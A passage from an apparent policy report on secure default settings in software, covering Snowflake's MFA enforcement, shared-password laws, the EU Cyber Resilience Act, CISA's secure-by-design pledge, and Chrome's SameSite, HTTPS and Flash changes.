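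When Snowflake disclosed the attacks on 30 May, it mostly blamed customers who had leaked their passwords and had not used MFA, CIO Dive reported. That was accurate but incomplete. The press called these the Snowflake breaches, and the company was about to host its annual conference. Before the conference ended, the chief executive, Sridhar Ramaswamy, told an interviewer, "It's clear that we have to do something about this," according to The Stack. Snowflake could have continued to argue that customers should have turned MFA on, but it evidently concluded within days that this defence would do it too much harm.

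By July 2024, Snowflake administrators could enforce MFA for all their users, according to ITPro's *New Snowflake security policies mean admins can now enforce mandatory MFA*. In September, Snowflake (2024) announced that accounts created from October onwards would require MFA by default for human users. Existing accounts have taken much longer. Later in 2024, Snowflake promised, as part of a voluntary pledge to CISA, to end password-only log-ins by November 2025, but it has since postponed the deadline by 11 months.

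| Stage | Plan announced in 2024 | Current plan |
|---|---|---|
| First | April 2025: MFA for people who use passwords, unless their company has set its own policy | September 2025 to January 2026: MFA for people who log in to Snowflake's website with a password |
| Second | August 2025: MFA for all people who use passwords | May to July 2026: MFA for all newly created human users, and no new passwords for programs |
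| Last | November 2025: no password-only log-ins by people or programs | August to October 2026: no password-only log-ins by people or programs |

Even the current plan exempts trial accounts and "reader" accounts. Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins* explains that the company revised the timetable in October 2025 and moved the final date from August to October 2026, after customers complained that the earlier milestones were too complex.

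Programs that log in to Snowflake without a person present were a large part of the difficulty. For example, a reporting tool that fetches last night's sales figures cannot confirm a log-in on a phone. When Snowflake interviewed more than 100 customers, it heard requests for a way to handle applications that supported only passwords. In response, it introduced access tokens that these applications can use instead of a password. The tokens expire and, by default, work only for a particular role. Snowflake also added support for the authenticator apps that many companies already used.

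Keboola, whose platform moves data between business systems, warned its customers in *Action Required* (2026) that any job still using a password would start to fail in the final stage. It scheduled the change for the Snowflake accounts it operates between 7 and 14 September, having postponed it from August because too many people would have been on holiday to fix the failures. Customers could easily overlook some of these passwords because they belonged to connections that ran in the background without anyone ever logging in.

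Snowflake has tried to make these cases visible with its *Strong Authentication Hub*, a page that shows administrators which users have logged in with only a password in the past 90 days and how to move each to something safer. Snowflake concedes in *The New Strong Authentication Hub* (2026) that the change "may not be as simple as flipping a switch", and administrators who need more time can extend their own deadline.

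### Whether hosted services change sooner

Hosted services, which vendors run on their own computers, have not consistently adopted safer defaults before software that customers install themselves, though there are good reasons to expect them to. The operator of a hosted service can see who uses a risky feature, can change the setting for every customer at once, and is named in the headlines when attackers break in.

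| Product | Who runs it | Safer default for new users | What happened to existing users |
|---|---|---|---|
| memcached | Customer | February 2018, days after reports of attacks | Ubuntu changed the setting in an update, while Red Hat issued instructions |
| MongoDB | Customer | 2017, five months (test release) to a year after the first ransom attacks | Protected only if they upgraded |
| Amazon S3 | Vendor | 2018 on the website, April 2023 for scripts | No change |
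| Microsoft log-ins | Vendor | October 2019 | Extended from May 2022 to tenants with untouched settings |
| Snowflake | Vendor | October 2024, about five months after it disclosed the breaches | Full enforcement between August and October 2026 |

Snowflake is the clearest counterexample. It could see which users lacked MFA and could reach all of them, and the breaches were publicly linked to its name. Yet it didn't require MFA for any user until after the attacks, and then took more than two years to finish the rollout. The volunteers behind memcached had none of those advantages and changed their default within days. S3, also a hosted service, has never applied its new default to old buckets.

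How many people need the risky feature, and how much losing it would disrupt each of them, explain these differences better than whether the vendor hosts the product. Hardly anyone used memcached over UDP, whereas thousands of reports and data transfers used passwords to log in to Snowflake. Hosting doesn't let a vendor avoid the disruption, but it helps the vendor measure it and reduce it customer by customer. Microsoft could identify the tenants that MFA would disrupt least, and Snowflake could show each administrator which log-ins were about to fail, but MongoDB could do neither for servers it did not know existed.

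A vendor that runs the service may also bear more of the losses. Slides published by Semperis, an identity security company, recommend justifying log-in protections in financial terms. Their example is Microsoft's Xbox gaming service, which loses money when players leave after someone steals their account, when banks reverse payments, and when customers call support. The vendor bears these losses directly, so s is higher than for a database that a customer installs and then neglects. But Snowflake's customers lost data that belonged to them and their clients, and Snowflake bore very little of that loss until the press took an interest.

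Attacks on a vendor's own systems can have a similar effect. Microsoft (2024) reported that it had sped up several security projects after the hacking group Midnight Blizzard attacked it. For example, it began enforcing MFA automatically instead of requiring it through policies. These measures seem to apply mainly to Microsoft's own tenants, so they are weak evidence about the defaults it gives customers.

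Hosted services have an advantage because the operator can keep tightening a default after setting it. According to Penn State's *Changes coming to strengthen multifactor authentication protections* (2026), Microsoft plans to end log-in codes by text message and phone call on 1 February 2027 because criminals can trick people into handing them over. On 1 September 2026, the university began prompting affected staff and students to register another method, though they can click "Not now" to postpone the prompt for 24 hours.

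## What laws and government pledges require

The vendors of databases, cloud storage and log-in systems mostly changed their defaults after attacks, without a law requiring it. Since 2018, lawmakers have begun to require some safe defaults. The first laws targeted one setting, the password shared by every unit of a product. The European Union then adopted a general duty that covers most software sold there, while the United States government has relied largely on a voluntary pledge. In the vendor's inequality, fines and lost sales raise R, and liability to injured customers raises s.

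### The shared default password

Manufacturers used to ship many cheap cameras, video recorders and routers with the same username and password on every unit. In 2016, malware called Mirai exploited this. An infected device contacted random internet addresses, looking for other devices that accepted Telnet, an old, unencrypted way of controlling a machine by text commands. It then tried about 60 common pairs of usernames and passwords, and if one worked, the new device joined the search.

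Mirai's operators hijacked hundreds of thousands of devices, including cameras, to build a botnet, a network of machines under one attacker's control. In October 2016, attackers used Mirai to flood Dyn, a company that helped browsers find the addresses of websites, with traffic. For parts of that day, many people could not reach Twitter, Netflix and other large sites. The cameras still worked, so their owners had little reason to notice. As with memcached, strangers bore most of the loss. A hardening guide would not always have helped, since on some models the owner could not change the password that Mirai used.

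California passed SB-327, the first law aimed at the problem, in 2018, and it took effect in January 2020. It requires makers of connected devices to include "reasonable" security features. If people can log in to a device from outside its local network, the maker meets the requirement by giving each unit its own password or by making the owner set a new one before first use. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so a customer cannot sue under it.

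ETSI, a European standards body, published EN 303 645 in 2020. This voluntary standard for consumer devices has 13 groups of security provisions, the first of which bans universal default passwords. The UK made the first three groups compulsory through the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act (PSTI), which came into force on 29 April 2024. Manufacturers must avoid shared passwords, give the public a way to report security problems, and state how long they will provide security updates.

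The UK password rule also bars some passwords that differ on every device but that an attacker could still work out. A manufacturer cannot number its passwords in sequence, such as "password1" and "password2", or derive them in an obvious way from public information such as the device's network address.

The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) enforces the law. It can serve a Compliance Notice, which orders a business to meet a specific duty by a deadline and may list the steps to take. The maximum penalty for serious breaches is £10 million or 4% of the company's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

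Many manufacturers are abroad, where a British regulator has little reach, but importers and distributors have duties too, according to Chambers and Partners' *Cybersecurity 2026*. This seems to have spread the rule through the supply chain. An adviser quoted in ITPro's *What is the PSTI Act and what are its implications?* said many clients had not heard of the law, but that John Lewis and other big retailers were raising it with them. This is only an anecdote, but manufacturers that ignore a foreign regulator may still respond to pressure from the retailers that buy their products.

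Attackers were still guessing passwords more than three years after California's law took effect. ITPro's *Everything you need to know about the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure* reports that nearly 98% of password-guessing attempts against Kaspersky's decoy devices in the first half of 2023 targeted Telnet. In the same period, analysts found more than 700 advertisements for flooding attacks, priced from £15 a day to £8,000 a month. These figures can't show whether the law worked, because they count attempts rather than successes and devices sold before 2020 were still in use.

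A device can satisfy the UK's password rule and still ship with Telnet switched on, sending its unique password over the network unencrypted. EN 303 645 also includes a provision for disabling unneeded interfaces, but the UK left it voluntary.

### A general duty in European law

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Annex I requires manufacturers to supply products "with a secure by default configuration" and to let users reset them to their original state. These duties apply fully from 11 December 2027.

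A manufacturer can agree to a configuration other than the secure default only for a product tailor-made for a particular purpose and a particular business user, and both sides must explicitly accept the different terms. A company that commissions its own warehouse system could agree to such terms, but a vendor that sells the same office suite to thousands of companies presumably could not rely on a clause in its standard contract.

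The Act does not define "secure by default configuration", but nearby requirements give some idea of what it involves. Products must limit their attack surface (the parts an attacker can reach) and control who has access. Where automatic security updates are appropriate, they must be on by default, with an easy way to opt out. In 2004, according to eWeek, turning on automatic updates by default was still illegal in some countries.

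A database that lets anyone connect without a password would clearly fail to meet the duty. The old macro setting in Office is a harder case, because it turned off macros from the internet by default but let users turn them on with one click. Microsoft could have argued that this met the duty, while a regulator could have replied that a protection so easy to override did not give a level of security appropriate to the risk.

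In July 2026, the European Commission adopted non-binding guidance on the Act. According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, manufacturers must not judge risks by their own tolerance for them, their commercial strategy or the cost. If they cannot reduce a risk enough, they may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. A vendor therefore cannot defend a risky default by pointing to the support calls that a safer one would cause, even though those calls are the main thing it weighs against the safer default.

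Vendors still have some discretion. If a requirement does not fit the nature of a product, the manufacturer can justify leaving it out and handle the risk another way, such as by limiting the product to trusted environments or warning users. A database vendor might tell customers to run its product only behind a firewall, which would again leave them to secure it by following instructions, as hardening guides did. However, the assessment must also consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product. After researchers found 40,000 open MongoDB servers, a vendor could hardly claim that it did not foresee customers leaving a database exposed.

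### Which software the Act covers

The EU Cyber Resilience Act defines a manufacturer as anyone who develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. A supermarket that puts its brand on another company's router is therefore the router's manufacturer. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* adds that small firms get no general exemption and that the Act applies to companies outside the EU.

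The Act does not cover software on its own if people only use it through a browser. It does cover a remote service if the manufacturer is responsible for it and an installed product would lose a function without it, such as the service that lets someone control their heating from a phone. The same test will matter for AI agents, some of which run on the user's computer and some only on the vendor's. Many other cloud services come under a separate EU directive on how organisations manage security risks.

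Open-source software, whose code anyone may use and change, is covered only when someone supplies it commercially. Orrick explains that, under the guidance, a free "community version" with almost the same code as a paid version does not count as placed on the market. A company that publishes both has the lighter duties of an open-source "steward" for the free one. Free software can still be covered if its maker earns money from it in another way, such as by promoting other products or requiring personal data for unrelated purposes.

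The table applies these rules to products from the earlier cases. The classifications are likely readings, since no court has yet ruled on them.

| Product | Likely position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Windows | Covered, as an "important" product with stricter assessment |
| Office installed on a computer | Covered, and Microsoft can assess it itself |
| Paid edition of an open-source database | Covered, and the vendor can assess it itself |
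| Free edition of the same database | Often outside the duty on defaults |
| memcached, published by volunteers | Outside the duty on defaults |
| Amazon S3 and Snowflake, used as hosted services | Mostly outside |

The Act therefore does not cover several of the defaults that exposed the most data. If a vendor charged extra for password protection, as Elastic once did, and its free edition qualified as open source, it might leave free users unprotected without breaching the duty. Companies that build open-source components into their own commercial products must check those components and are responsible for the security of the whole product, so users should get some protection that way.

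The duty applies to a product placed on the market before 11 December 2027 only if the manufacturer later modifies it substantially. New features often count as a substantial modification, but an update that only lowers security risk without changing the product's purpose does not. A vendor should therefore be able to tighten an old default through such an update without triggering a new assessment of the product, which removes one possible reason to leave the default alone.

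According to Orrick, the guidance treats versions of a program with different configurations or enabled functions as different products. A vendor presumably cannot assess a locked-down version and use that assessment to sell an open one, even if both contain the same code.

### How an assessor could test a default

Manufacturers assess most products themselves and declare that they comply. Products on the "important" list, which includes operating systems, browsers, routers and firewalls, face stricter procedures that can involve an independent body.

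Manufacturers would normally work from a harmonised standard, a technical document that the EU has recognised. A product that meets one is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. But cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) reported that the EU had not yet recognised any standard for the Act, although several drafts were well advanced. Manufacturers had less than 17 months before the Act applied in full.

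In July 2026, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published version 1.0 of its *Secure by Design and Default Playbook* after a consultation that drew 28 contributions. The playbook maps its security principles to the Act's requirements. It also discusses machine-readable attestations, which could eventually let customers check a vendor's claims automatically. The consultancy IBF Solutions notes that the final version, unlike the draft, lists intended outcomes, including secure default configurations.

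An assessor does not need a finished standard to check the basics. A reasonable test of a default configuration could go as follows:

1. Install the product, accept every suggested choice, and list the accounts, network services and features that are active.
2. Try to connect from another computer without a password, and then with passwords from the manual and from lists that attackers use.
3. Read the vendor's hardening guide and ask why each recommended setting is not already the default.
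4. Check that security updates install automatically, where the Act requires this, and that the user can opt out.
5. Change several settings, reset the product, and repeat the first two steps.

MongoDB's old default would have failed the second step within minutes. Microsoft Office, with its "Enable Content" button, would have passed most of the list, so an assessor would also have to try the overrides and judge how easily an attacker could persuade a user to use them.

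A default is easier to inspect than a flaw hidden in code, because anyone with a copy of the product can look at it. National authorities can buy products under a cover identity and check a whole category at once in coordinated "sweeps", without waiting for an attack or asking the vendor for its source code.

Manufacturers have to keep testing their products throughout the support period, which is usually at least five years. Orrick notes that they must also review whether new threats require different tests. A default acceptable in 2027 may therefore need to change by 2030.

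### Fines, withdrawals and reports

The European Union set the maximum fine for breaking the Annex I requirements at €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher once turnover exceeds €600 million, so above that point the maximum fine grows with the vendor, whereas a flat fine would matter less as the vendor grew. Open-source stewards do not face fines.

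The effect depends on how likely a fine is. The vendor in the earlier example would change its default if R rose above $1.4 million a year. If we treat euros and dollars as equal, a 10% yearly chance of a €15 million fine would be enough. If authorities typically imposed a tenth of the maximum, the chance would have to exceed 93%. Authorities can also order a manufacturer to fix, withdraw or recall a product. A vendor with large European sales might fear a withdrawal more than the fine.

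The reporting duties began earlier, on 11 September 2026, and cover products already on the market. Manufacturers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe security incidents. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) sets out the deadlines:

| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
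|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available | One month after the 72-hour notification |

These reports could help show how often attackers use a particular feature. Every two years, ENISA will submit a report on trends to the Cooperation Group, an EU body in which member states work together on cybersecurity, and vendors will benefit if its findings become public. However, the Act's preamble describes an exploited vulnerability as one where an attacker has used a "flaw" in the product. Its examples include a weak log-in function, so a shared default password probably qualifies. A macro or AutoRun program that works as designed is a less obvious case. If manufacturers don't report this kind of abuse,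 the new statistics will include little about the features that safer defaults are supposed to control.

### When an unsafe default is a defect

The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets people harmed by a defective product, including software, claim compensation from its manufacturer. Member states have to apply the new rules to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Liability is strict, so the injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A manufacturer can also be liable for damage caused by failing to provide security updates.

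A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must take relevant cybersecurity requirements into account. An unsafe default could therefore make a product defective. Suppose every unit of a smart heating controller has the same password, an attacker uses it to turn off someone's heating in January, and the pipes burst and flood the house. The owner would have a strong argument that the controller was defective.

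The Cyber Resilience Act could strengthen the argument. If a product violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, a court will presume the product was defective unless the manufacturer shows otherwise. The Act's requirement to supply a secure default configuration may well qualify, but it starts to apply a year after the new liability rules. During that year, a claimant will have to rely more on what people are entitled to expect.

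The manufacturer cannot escape liability just because a criminal caused the damage, but it can ask a court to reduce the compensation if the owner was also at fault. That defence seems much stronger against an owner who deliberately turned a protection off than against one who never opened the settings menu. The directive therefore weakens the vendor's usual reply that the customer could have changed the setting.

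The directive does not help most victims in the earlier cases, though. It compensates people for death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of data they do not use professionally. A company that pays a ransom for its database, or stops work because of a malicious macro, cannot claim under it. The directive should therefore increase the vendor's share of the losses for heating controllers and baby monitors, but barely change it for business databases.

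### The American pledge

American policy has also tried to move responsibility from users to manufacturers. GovCIO Media's *How CISA's 'Secure by Design' Guides Cybersecurity in Software Development* describes this as a White House priority at the time. CISA published its secure-by-design guidance in 2023, but it was only advice. That September, the agency asked vendors of school software for public commitments, and THE Journal's *CISA Launches Secure by Design Pledge with 6 Ed Tech Vendors* (2023) listed six that had agreed.

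A broader pledge for business software followed in May 2024, with 68 companies at its launch. Signers promised to show measurable progress within a year on seven goals:

- more use of multifactor authentication
- fewer default passwords
- fewer vulnerabilities of at least one common type
- more customers installing security patches
- a policy that allows outsiders to test products and report problems
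- fuller public records of vulnerabilities
- better means for customers to find evidence of a break-in

Only the first two of the pledge's seven goals directly concern default settings, and the pledge doesn't include a general promise to ship products in a safe configuration. A company could make progress on all seven goals and still leave other risky features on by default.

The number of signers has grown. An undated copy of CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers* lists 267 companies, and Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026) put the number at 367 in June 2026. But much of the programme's leadership had left CISA by the end of April 2025, including Bob Lord and the two advisers who presented it to GovCIO Media's audience, Jack Cable and Lauren Zabierek. The growth in signers therefore doesn't show that CISA has more staff to examine what they do.

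The pledge can look like publicity because signers face no penalty for missing a goal. CISA lets each signer decide how to meet a goal and how to demonstrate it, and a company can begin with a few products and publish a plan for the rest. When SecurityScorecard signed, it announced that it already met all seven goals. If so, the pledge can't have changed much about its products. CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* links to the companies' own accounts of their work, with a disclaimer that the agency does not endorse them.

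Supporters reply that the pledge is supposed to work through publicity. Klappholz, in *Nearly 70 software vendors sign up to CISA’s cyber resilience program*, quotes one who argued that buyers would be able to see whether companies had taken the promised steps. Bright Defense similarly suggests that purchasing departments use the list to question their suppliers. If enough large customers did this, R would rise without any fine. But buyers would have to read the progress reports, because the list shows only which companies made the promise.

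Snowflake postponed the date it had pledged for ending password-only log-ins, and CISA could not make it keep the original date. But because Snowflake had publicly committed to a specific change, customers could see the delay, and the company has continued with the work. The 2024 breaches were probably a much stronger reason to act than the pledge, since Snowflake had decided to change its log-ins before it made the pledge.

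CISA compares its programme to the 1960s campaign for safer cars, in which Ralph Nader linked car design to road deaths. People had known for decades that cars needed seat belts and better brakes. The comparison is fair, but it suggests that a pledge may not be enough. Congress passed a vehicle safety law in 1966, and federal rules soon required seat belts in new cars.

### Naming one setting or stating a duty

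A ban on shared passwords is easy to enforce. An inspector can buy two units of the same camera and compare their passwords. The manufacturer also knows what to do, and it can't argue that its customers prefer the old setting. Enforcing the general duty in the Cyber Resilience Act may require an authority to show what risks a product faces and why its configuration doesn't address them, and the manufacturer can dispute both points.

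But a rule about one setting covers very little, and it can go out of date. Passwords were the right target after Mirai, but a ban on shared passwords would not have stopped attacks through AutoRun, Office macros or memcached. Nor does it protect a device that exposes a service without asking for a password. The goals in CISA's pledge could also go out of date. For example, codes sent by text message count as multifactor authentication, but Microsoft already plans to stop accepting them.

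A general duty can apply to features that nobody had thought of when the law was written, but it still depends on someone recognising the danger. If the Cyber Resilience Act had existed in 2001, a regulator might have accepted Microsoft's view that leaving the Windows XP firewall off was reasonable, at least until the Blaster worm spread. Regulators may act more quickly against a default that attackers are already abusing than against one that only looks risky.

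Laws can combine the two kinds of rule. California requires reasonable security and names a password arrangement that satisfies the requirement for log-ins. The EU leaves the details to harmonised standards, which experts can revise without new legislation. Once the EU recognises those standards, assessors will have specific settings to check. If none is ready by December 2027, authorities could sensibly start with clear cases, such as a router that ships with the same password on every unit, and leave disputes about warnings and overrides for later.

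## How vendors change a default without breaking existing use

By the time a breach or a new law persuades a vendor to choose a safer default, customers and other companies' software usually depend on the old one. Microsoft withdrew its block on Office macros for a few weeks after customers complained, and the firewall in Windows XP's second service pack interfered with some of Microsoft's own tools. Browser makers have had a lot of practice with this problem, because a user whose bank's website stops working can switch to another browser within minutes. Their experience and the earlier cases suggest a procedure of eight steps:

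1. **Measure who uses the risky behaviour.** Otherwise the vendor can't tell a minor nuisance from a widespread outage, and doesn't know whom to contact.
2. **Supply a safe substitute.** People who still need the feature will otherwise look for a way to turn the whole protection off.
3. **Warn developers.** If they first hear of the change from their own customers, they have to write a fix while their product is broken.
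4. **Change new installations first.** Nobody's work depends on the old setting there yet, so the vendor can find problems without breaking working systems.
5. **Widen by release channel.** If the tests missed something, it affects only some users, and the vendor can still go back.
6. **Give administrators a time-limited exception.** A company that can't adapt in time might otherwise refuse the whole update, including its security fixes.
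7. **Change existing installations.** Customers who never review their settings would otherwise stay exposed for as long as they keep the product.
8. **Narrow the override.** An attacker can otherwise talk users into undoing the change.

Few changes need all eight. The maintainers of memcached could reasonably skip most of them when they turned off UDP, which hardly anyone used.

Staging a change also gives attackers more time to exploit the old default. In the earlier example, the safer default prevented $6 million of losses a year and cost the vendor and its users $5 million. If that is a one-time cost and careful staging would cut it to $1 million, staging saves $4 million. But each month of delay allows another $500,000 of losses, so staging is worthwhile only if it delays the change by less than eight months.

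### Chrome's default for cookies

A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in the browser, which sends it back with later requests. Cookies keep a customer logged in to a bank's website, for example. Browsers used to attach a site's cookies to every request to that site, even if a page on a different site had triggered it. An attacker could therefore put a hidden form on his own page that submitted a request to the bank to change the visitor's password. The visitor's browser would send the bank's cookie along with the form, so the request would look genuine. Security engineers call this attack cross-site request forgery.

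In April 2016, Chrome began letting developers label cookies with one of three "SameSite" policies. *The State of the SameSite* (Khodayari and Pellegrino) describes these policies in detail.

| Label | What the browser does when another site triggers the request |
|---|---|
| Strict | Never sends the cookie |
| Lax | Sends it if the user follows a link, but not with most submitted forms or with embedded images and frames |
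| None | Always sends it |

Chrome used to treat unlabelled cookies as None, so it protected only sites whose developers had opted in. The new default treated them as Lax. Developers could restore the old behaviour for a cookie by labelling it None, as long as the browser sent it only over encrypted connections.

Shortly before the launch, Google's engineers posted their measurements to a mailing list for Chromium, the open-source project Chrome is based on. About 52% of page visits involved at least one cookie that the new rule would block. The engineers considered this a loose upper bound on the damage, because a site can lose a cookie without the user noticing. Of the requests that would lose cookies, 79% went to sites the user had never really interacted with. The engineers also tested logging in and out on nearly 400 of the most affected sites and found problems on fewer than 15.

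Half the users of Chrome's test versions received the new rule during this period. They did not reload pages or fail to log in significantly more often than other users, but they loaded 3% fewer pages. The engineers concluded there was "a very modest amount of breakage". This may understate the problem, since they had listed fewer page loads as a possible sign that people were giving up on broken sites.

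Microsoft had found a more specific problem with the many websites that let people log in through a Microsoft account. Such a site stores a cookie, sends the user to Microsoft, and checks the cookie when Microsoft sends the user back with a submitted form. Under the new rule, the browser would not send the cookie with that form. The site would treat the log-in as failed and restart it, leaving the user in a loop. Microsoft could not fix this centrally because every affected site had to change its own code.

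Chrome therefore added an exception that sends an unlabelled cookie with such a form if the cookie is no more than two minutes old. The exception kept most log-ins working while developers added labels. One engineer in the thread doubted that two minutes was enough for someone who had to find their phone.

Developers also got warnings in the browser's developer console from September 2019, as *Intent to Implement and Ship* (Chen, 2019) had proposed. The number of top 1,000 sites that used the None label on cross-site cookies rose from 58 in October to 237 in December. Google also contacted the owners of the most affected sites directly, which was practical because about 25 sites accounted for half of all cross-site cookies in one data set.

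### The rollback and the return

According to Chromium's *SameSite Updates*, Google began applying the rule to a limited group of ordinary Chrome users in the week of 17 February 2020 and widened the group twice in March. On 3 April it reversed the change for all of them. Chromium Blog's *Temporarily rolling back SameSite Cookie Changes* (2020) cited the COVID-19 pandemic. PortSwigger's *Browser developer intends to renew its privacy efforts over the summer* reported that Google wanted to avoid disrupting banks, online grocers and government services.

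The pandemic was only part of the reason Google withdrew the rule. In an email quoted by Mozilla engineer Veditz (2020), Google's Mike West wrote that the rule had reached about half of ordinary users and that Google pulled it because of "some unexpected breakage at a particularly bad time". The tests had evidently missed some problems. Because Google had widened the change gradually, about half of Chrome's users never experienced them, but the rule still reached a very large number of people.

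Google resumed the rollout on 14 July and set its target to 100% of users on 11 August. Khodayari and Pellegrino checked the result independently in February 2021. They had picked 633 cross-site requests at random from 211 popular websites. All the requests involved unlabelled cookies before the change. Developers had since fixed 81% of them, but the other 120 no longer worked. Of those, 93 were for advertising or tracking, which few users would miss. Only 1 of 81 log-in functions was broken, but 8 of 62 live chat windows were.

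The Lax default gives substantial but incomplete protection. Khodayari and Pellegrino found that about 90% of the requests that changed something on the top 1,000 sites used the kind of form that Lax covers. The rest were ordinary link-style requests, which the browser still sends with cookies.

Mozilla tried the same default in Firefox but paused the work in favour of a different protection it was already building. Braun, a Mozilla engineer, recalls that in 2021 the company found the default would break many websites without the two-minute exception, while with the exception "a lot of exploits that were supposed to be prevented remain possible". This objection is serious, because each concession that makes a default easier to ship can also reduce d, the share of attacks it prevents. Google accepted the weaker version, which protected most unlabelled cookies only once they were two minutes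 old.

### Waiting for HTTPS to become normal

Google took much longer to change how Chrome treats websites that don't use encryption. When a page loads over plain HTTP, someone on the same network can read it or alter it on the way, for example by inserting malware. HTTPS prevents this by encrypting the connection. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that only about 30–45% of the pages people opened in Chrome in 2015 used HTTPS. By around 2020 the share had reached 95–99%.

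That rise made a safer default practical. Suppose a browser asks permission before opening any HTTP page, and someone opens 100 pages a day. If 40% of pages use HTTPS, the browser asks 60 times a day, and the user will soon click through without reading. If 98% of pages use HTTPS, the browser asks only twice a day.

In Chromium's *Marking HTTP As Non-Secure*, Google's security engineers had suggested tying each change in how browsers label sites to the share of use that was secure. Browsers would mark HTTP sites as dubious once that share passed 65%, and as non-secure once it passed 75%. Above 85%, they could stop marking secure sites, because security would be the normal state. The engineers called this a "strawman proposal", meaning a rough version for others to criticise. They also suggested fixed dates as an alternative, and Google later announced dates.

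| Date | What Chrome did |
|---|---|
| January 2017 | Labelled HTTP pages "Not Secure" if they asked for passwords or card details |
| October 2017 | Extended the label to HTTP pages where the user typed anything, and to all HTTP pages in private browsing |
| July 2018 | Labelled all HTTP pages |
| 2022 | Offered an opt-in setting that asks before opening an HTTP site |
| 2025 | Turned the setting on for a small percentage of users as a trial |
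| 2026 (planned for April) | Turned it on for more than a billion people who had chosen enhanced protection |
| October 2026 | Turned it on for everyone |

The last change shipped on schedule. In *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) confirmed on 21 October that the change covered all users by default. They explain that the older label appeared too late, after the browser had made the connection. It also never appeared when an HTTP address immediately redirected to an HTTPS one, although an attacker could hijack the first HTTP request.

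Waiting longer would have achieved little, because the share of HTTPS had barely moved since 2020. The companies responsible for much of the remaining HTTP traffic could often have switched without great technical difficulty, but Thompson and colleagues write that many had not paid attention to it. A usage threshold is useful while usage is changing, but once usage levels off, the vendor has to push the remaining users itself. A year before the change, Google contacted the companies with the most HTTP visits.

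Google also reduced the number of warnings by exempting private addresses, such as the one people use to configure a home router. These can't easily get a trusted certificate, and an attacker would have to be on the same local network. The exemption makes a large difference for some groups. On Linux, 84% of page visits used HTTPS, but nearly 97% did when Thompson and colleagues left out private sites. Makers of home devices also needed a way for secure web pages to contact their devices over HTTP, which Chrome used to block. Chrome now allows this if the user grants permission.

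After a user allows an HTTP site, Chrome asks again only if they have not visited it for at least two weeks. According to Help Net Security's *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (2026), nearly 95% of desktop users see no warning in a given week and fewer than 1% see three or more. In the earlier trial, 95% of users saw fewer than three warnings.

The user can still click "Continue to site", so the warning resembles the old "Enable Content" button in Office, but it should hold people's attention better because it is rare. The attacker also has less opportunity to persuade the user. An Office document can include instructions to click the button, whereas the attacker's web page has not loaded when the user decides. He could still put instructions in the email that contains the link. Google has published how often the warning appears but not how often people click through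 it, which would be a more direct measure of how much it protects them.

### Flash, from a click to removal

Chrome still opens HTTP sites if the user agrees, but browser makers eventually removed Flash. Flash was Adobe's browser add-on for animations, games and video, and attackers exploited its flaws for years. In late 2016 Chrome began to require the user's permission before running Flash on most sites. In July 2019 it turned Flash off by default, though users could turn it back on in settings. It removed Flash in January 2021, just after Adobe stopped supporting it.

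By 2017, browsers could play video and animations without an add-on, so most websites had a substitute for Flash. Google reported that year that the share of desktop Chrome users who visited a page with Flash each day had fallen from 80% to 17% in three years. Adobe announced Flash's end date the same year, which gave the remaining sites more than three years to move.

South Africa's tax authority, for example, still had online forms that needed Flash in January 2021, so it released its own browser. Removal is the strongest form of step eight, but it leaves people who still need the feature with only unofficial or outdated software, which may well be less safe.

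### Recall and the advantage of deciding before release

A vendor can avoid all of this work by choosing the safer default before anyone uses the product. In May 2024, Microsoft announced Recall for a new range of computers. This Windows feature takes a screenshot every few seconds so that people can later search for something they saw. Microsoft intended to have it on by default, but under pressure changed the default to off before release.

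Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, examined an early version of Recall and showed that malware on the computer could copy its searchable record of what the user had looked at. Less than three weeks after announcing Recall, Microsoft made it opt-in. A few days before the computers went on sale in June, it postponed the feature. Testers received a redesigned version that November, and Microsoft released it more widely in April 2025. In that version, Recall stays off until the user turns it on, requires the user to confirm their identity before it shows anything, and can be uninstalled. On company-managed computers, it is unavailable unless an administrator allows it.

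The delay of about ten months was expensive, but Microsoft spent most of it redesigning how Recall protects the stored pictures. Changing the default cost very little. No customer's work depended on Recall, so f in the vendor's inequality was effectively zero, and Microsoft did not need a substitute, a warning period or an exception for administrators.

Critics of Recall also had an unusual chance to object before its release. Microsoft announced the feature with great publicity a month before it went on sale, so outsiders could examine it while the default was still easy to change. If a vendor adds a feature quietly in a routine update, customers may be using it before anyone objects.

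### Customers who stay on the old setting

A vendor can avoid most complaints by stopping after step four and leaving existing installations alone, as Amazon did with old storage buckets. The old default then disappears only as customers replace their installations. If they replace a fifth of them each year, 41% still have the old default after four years and 11% after ten. Attackers can search for the remaining installations, and the customers who keep them longest are probably the least likely to have reviewed their settings.

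Having two groups with different protection also confuses the people who support both. Chrome's cookie rule took effect in its Android browser in 2020, but not in WebView, the component other Android apps use to show web pages. Under Chromium's later plan, an app gets the new rule in WebView only when its developer updates it for Android 12 or newer. The same website can therefore have the protection in Chrome but lack it in an old app on the same phone. Khodayari and Pellegrino tested 14 browsers and found seven differences in how they applied SameSite cookie policies, so a developer who relies on the default can't be sure what a visitor's browser will do.

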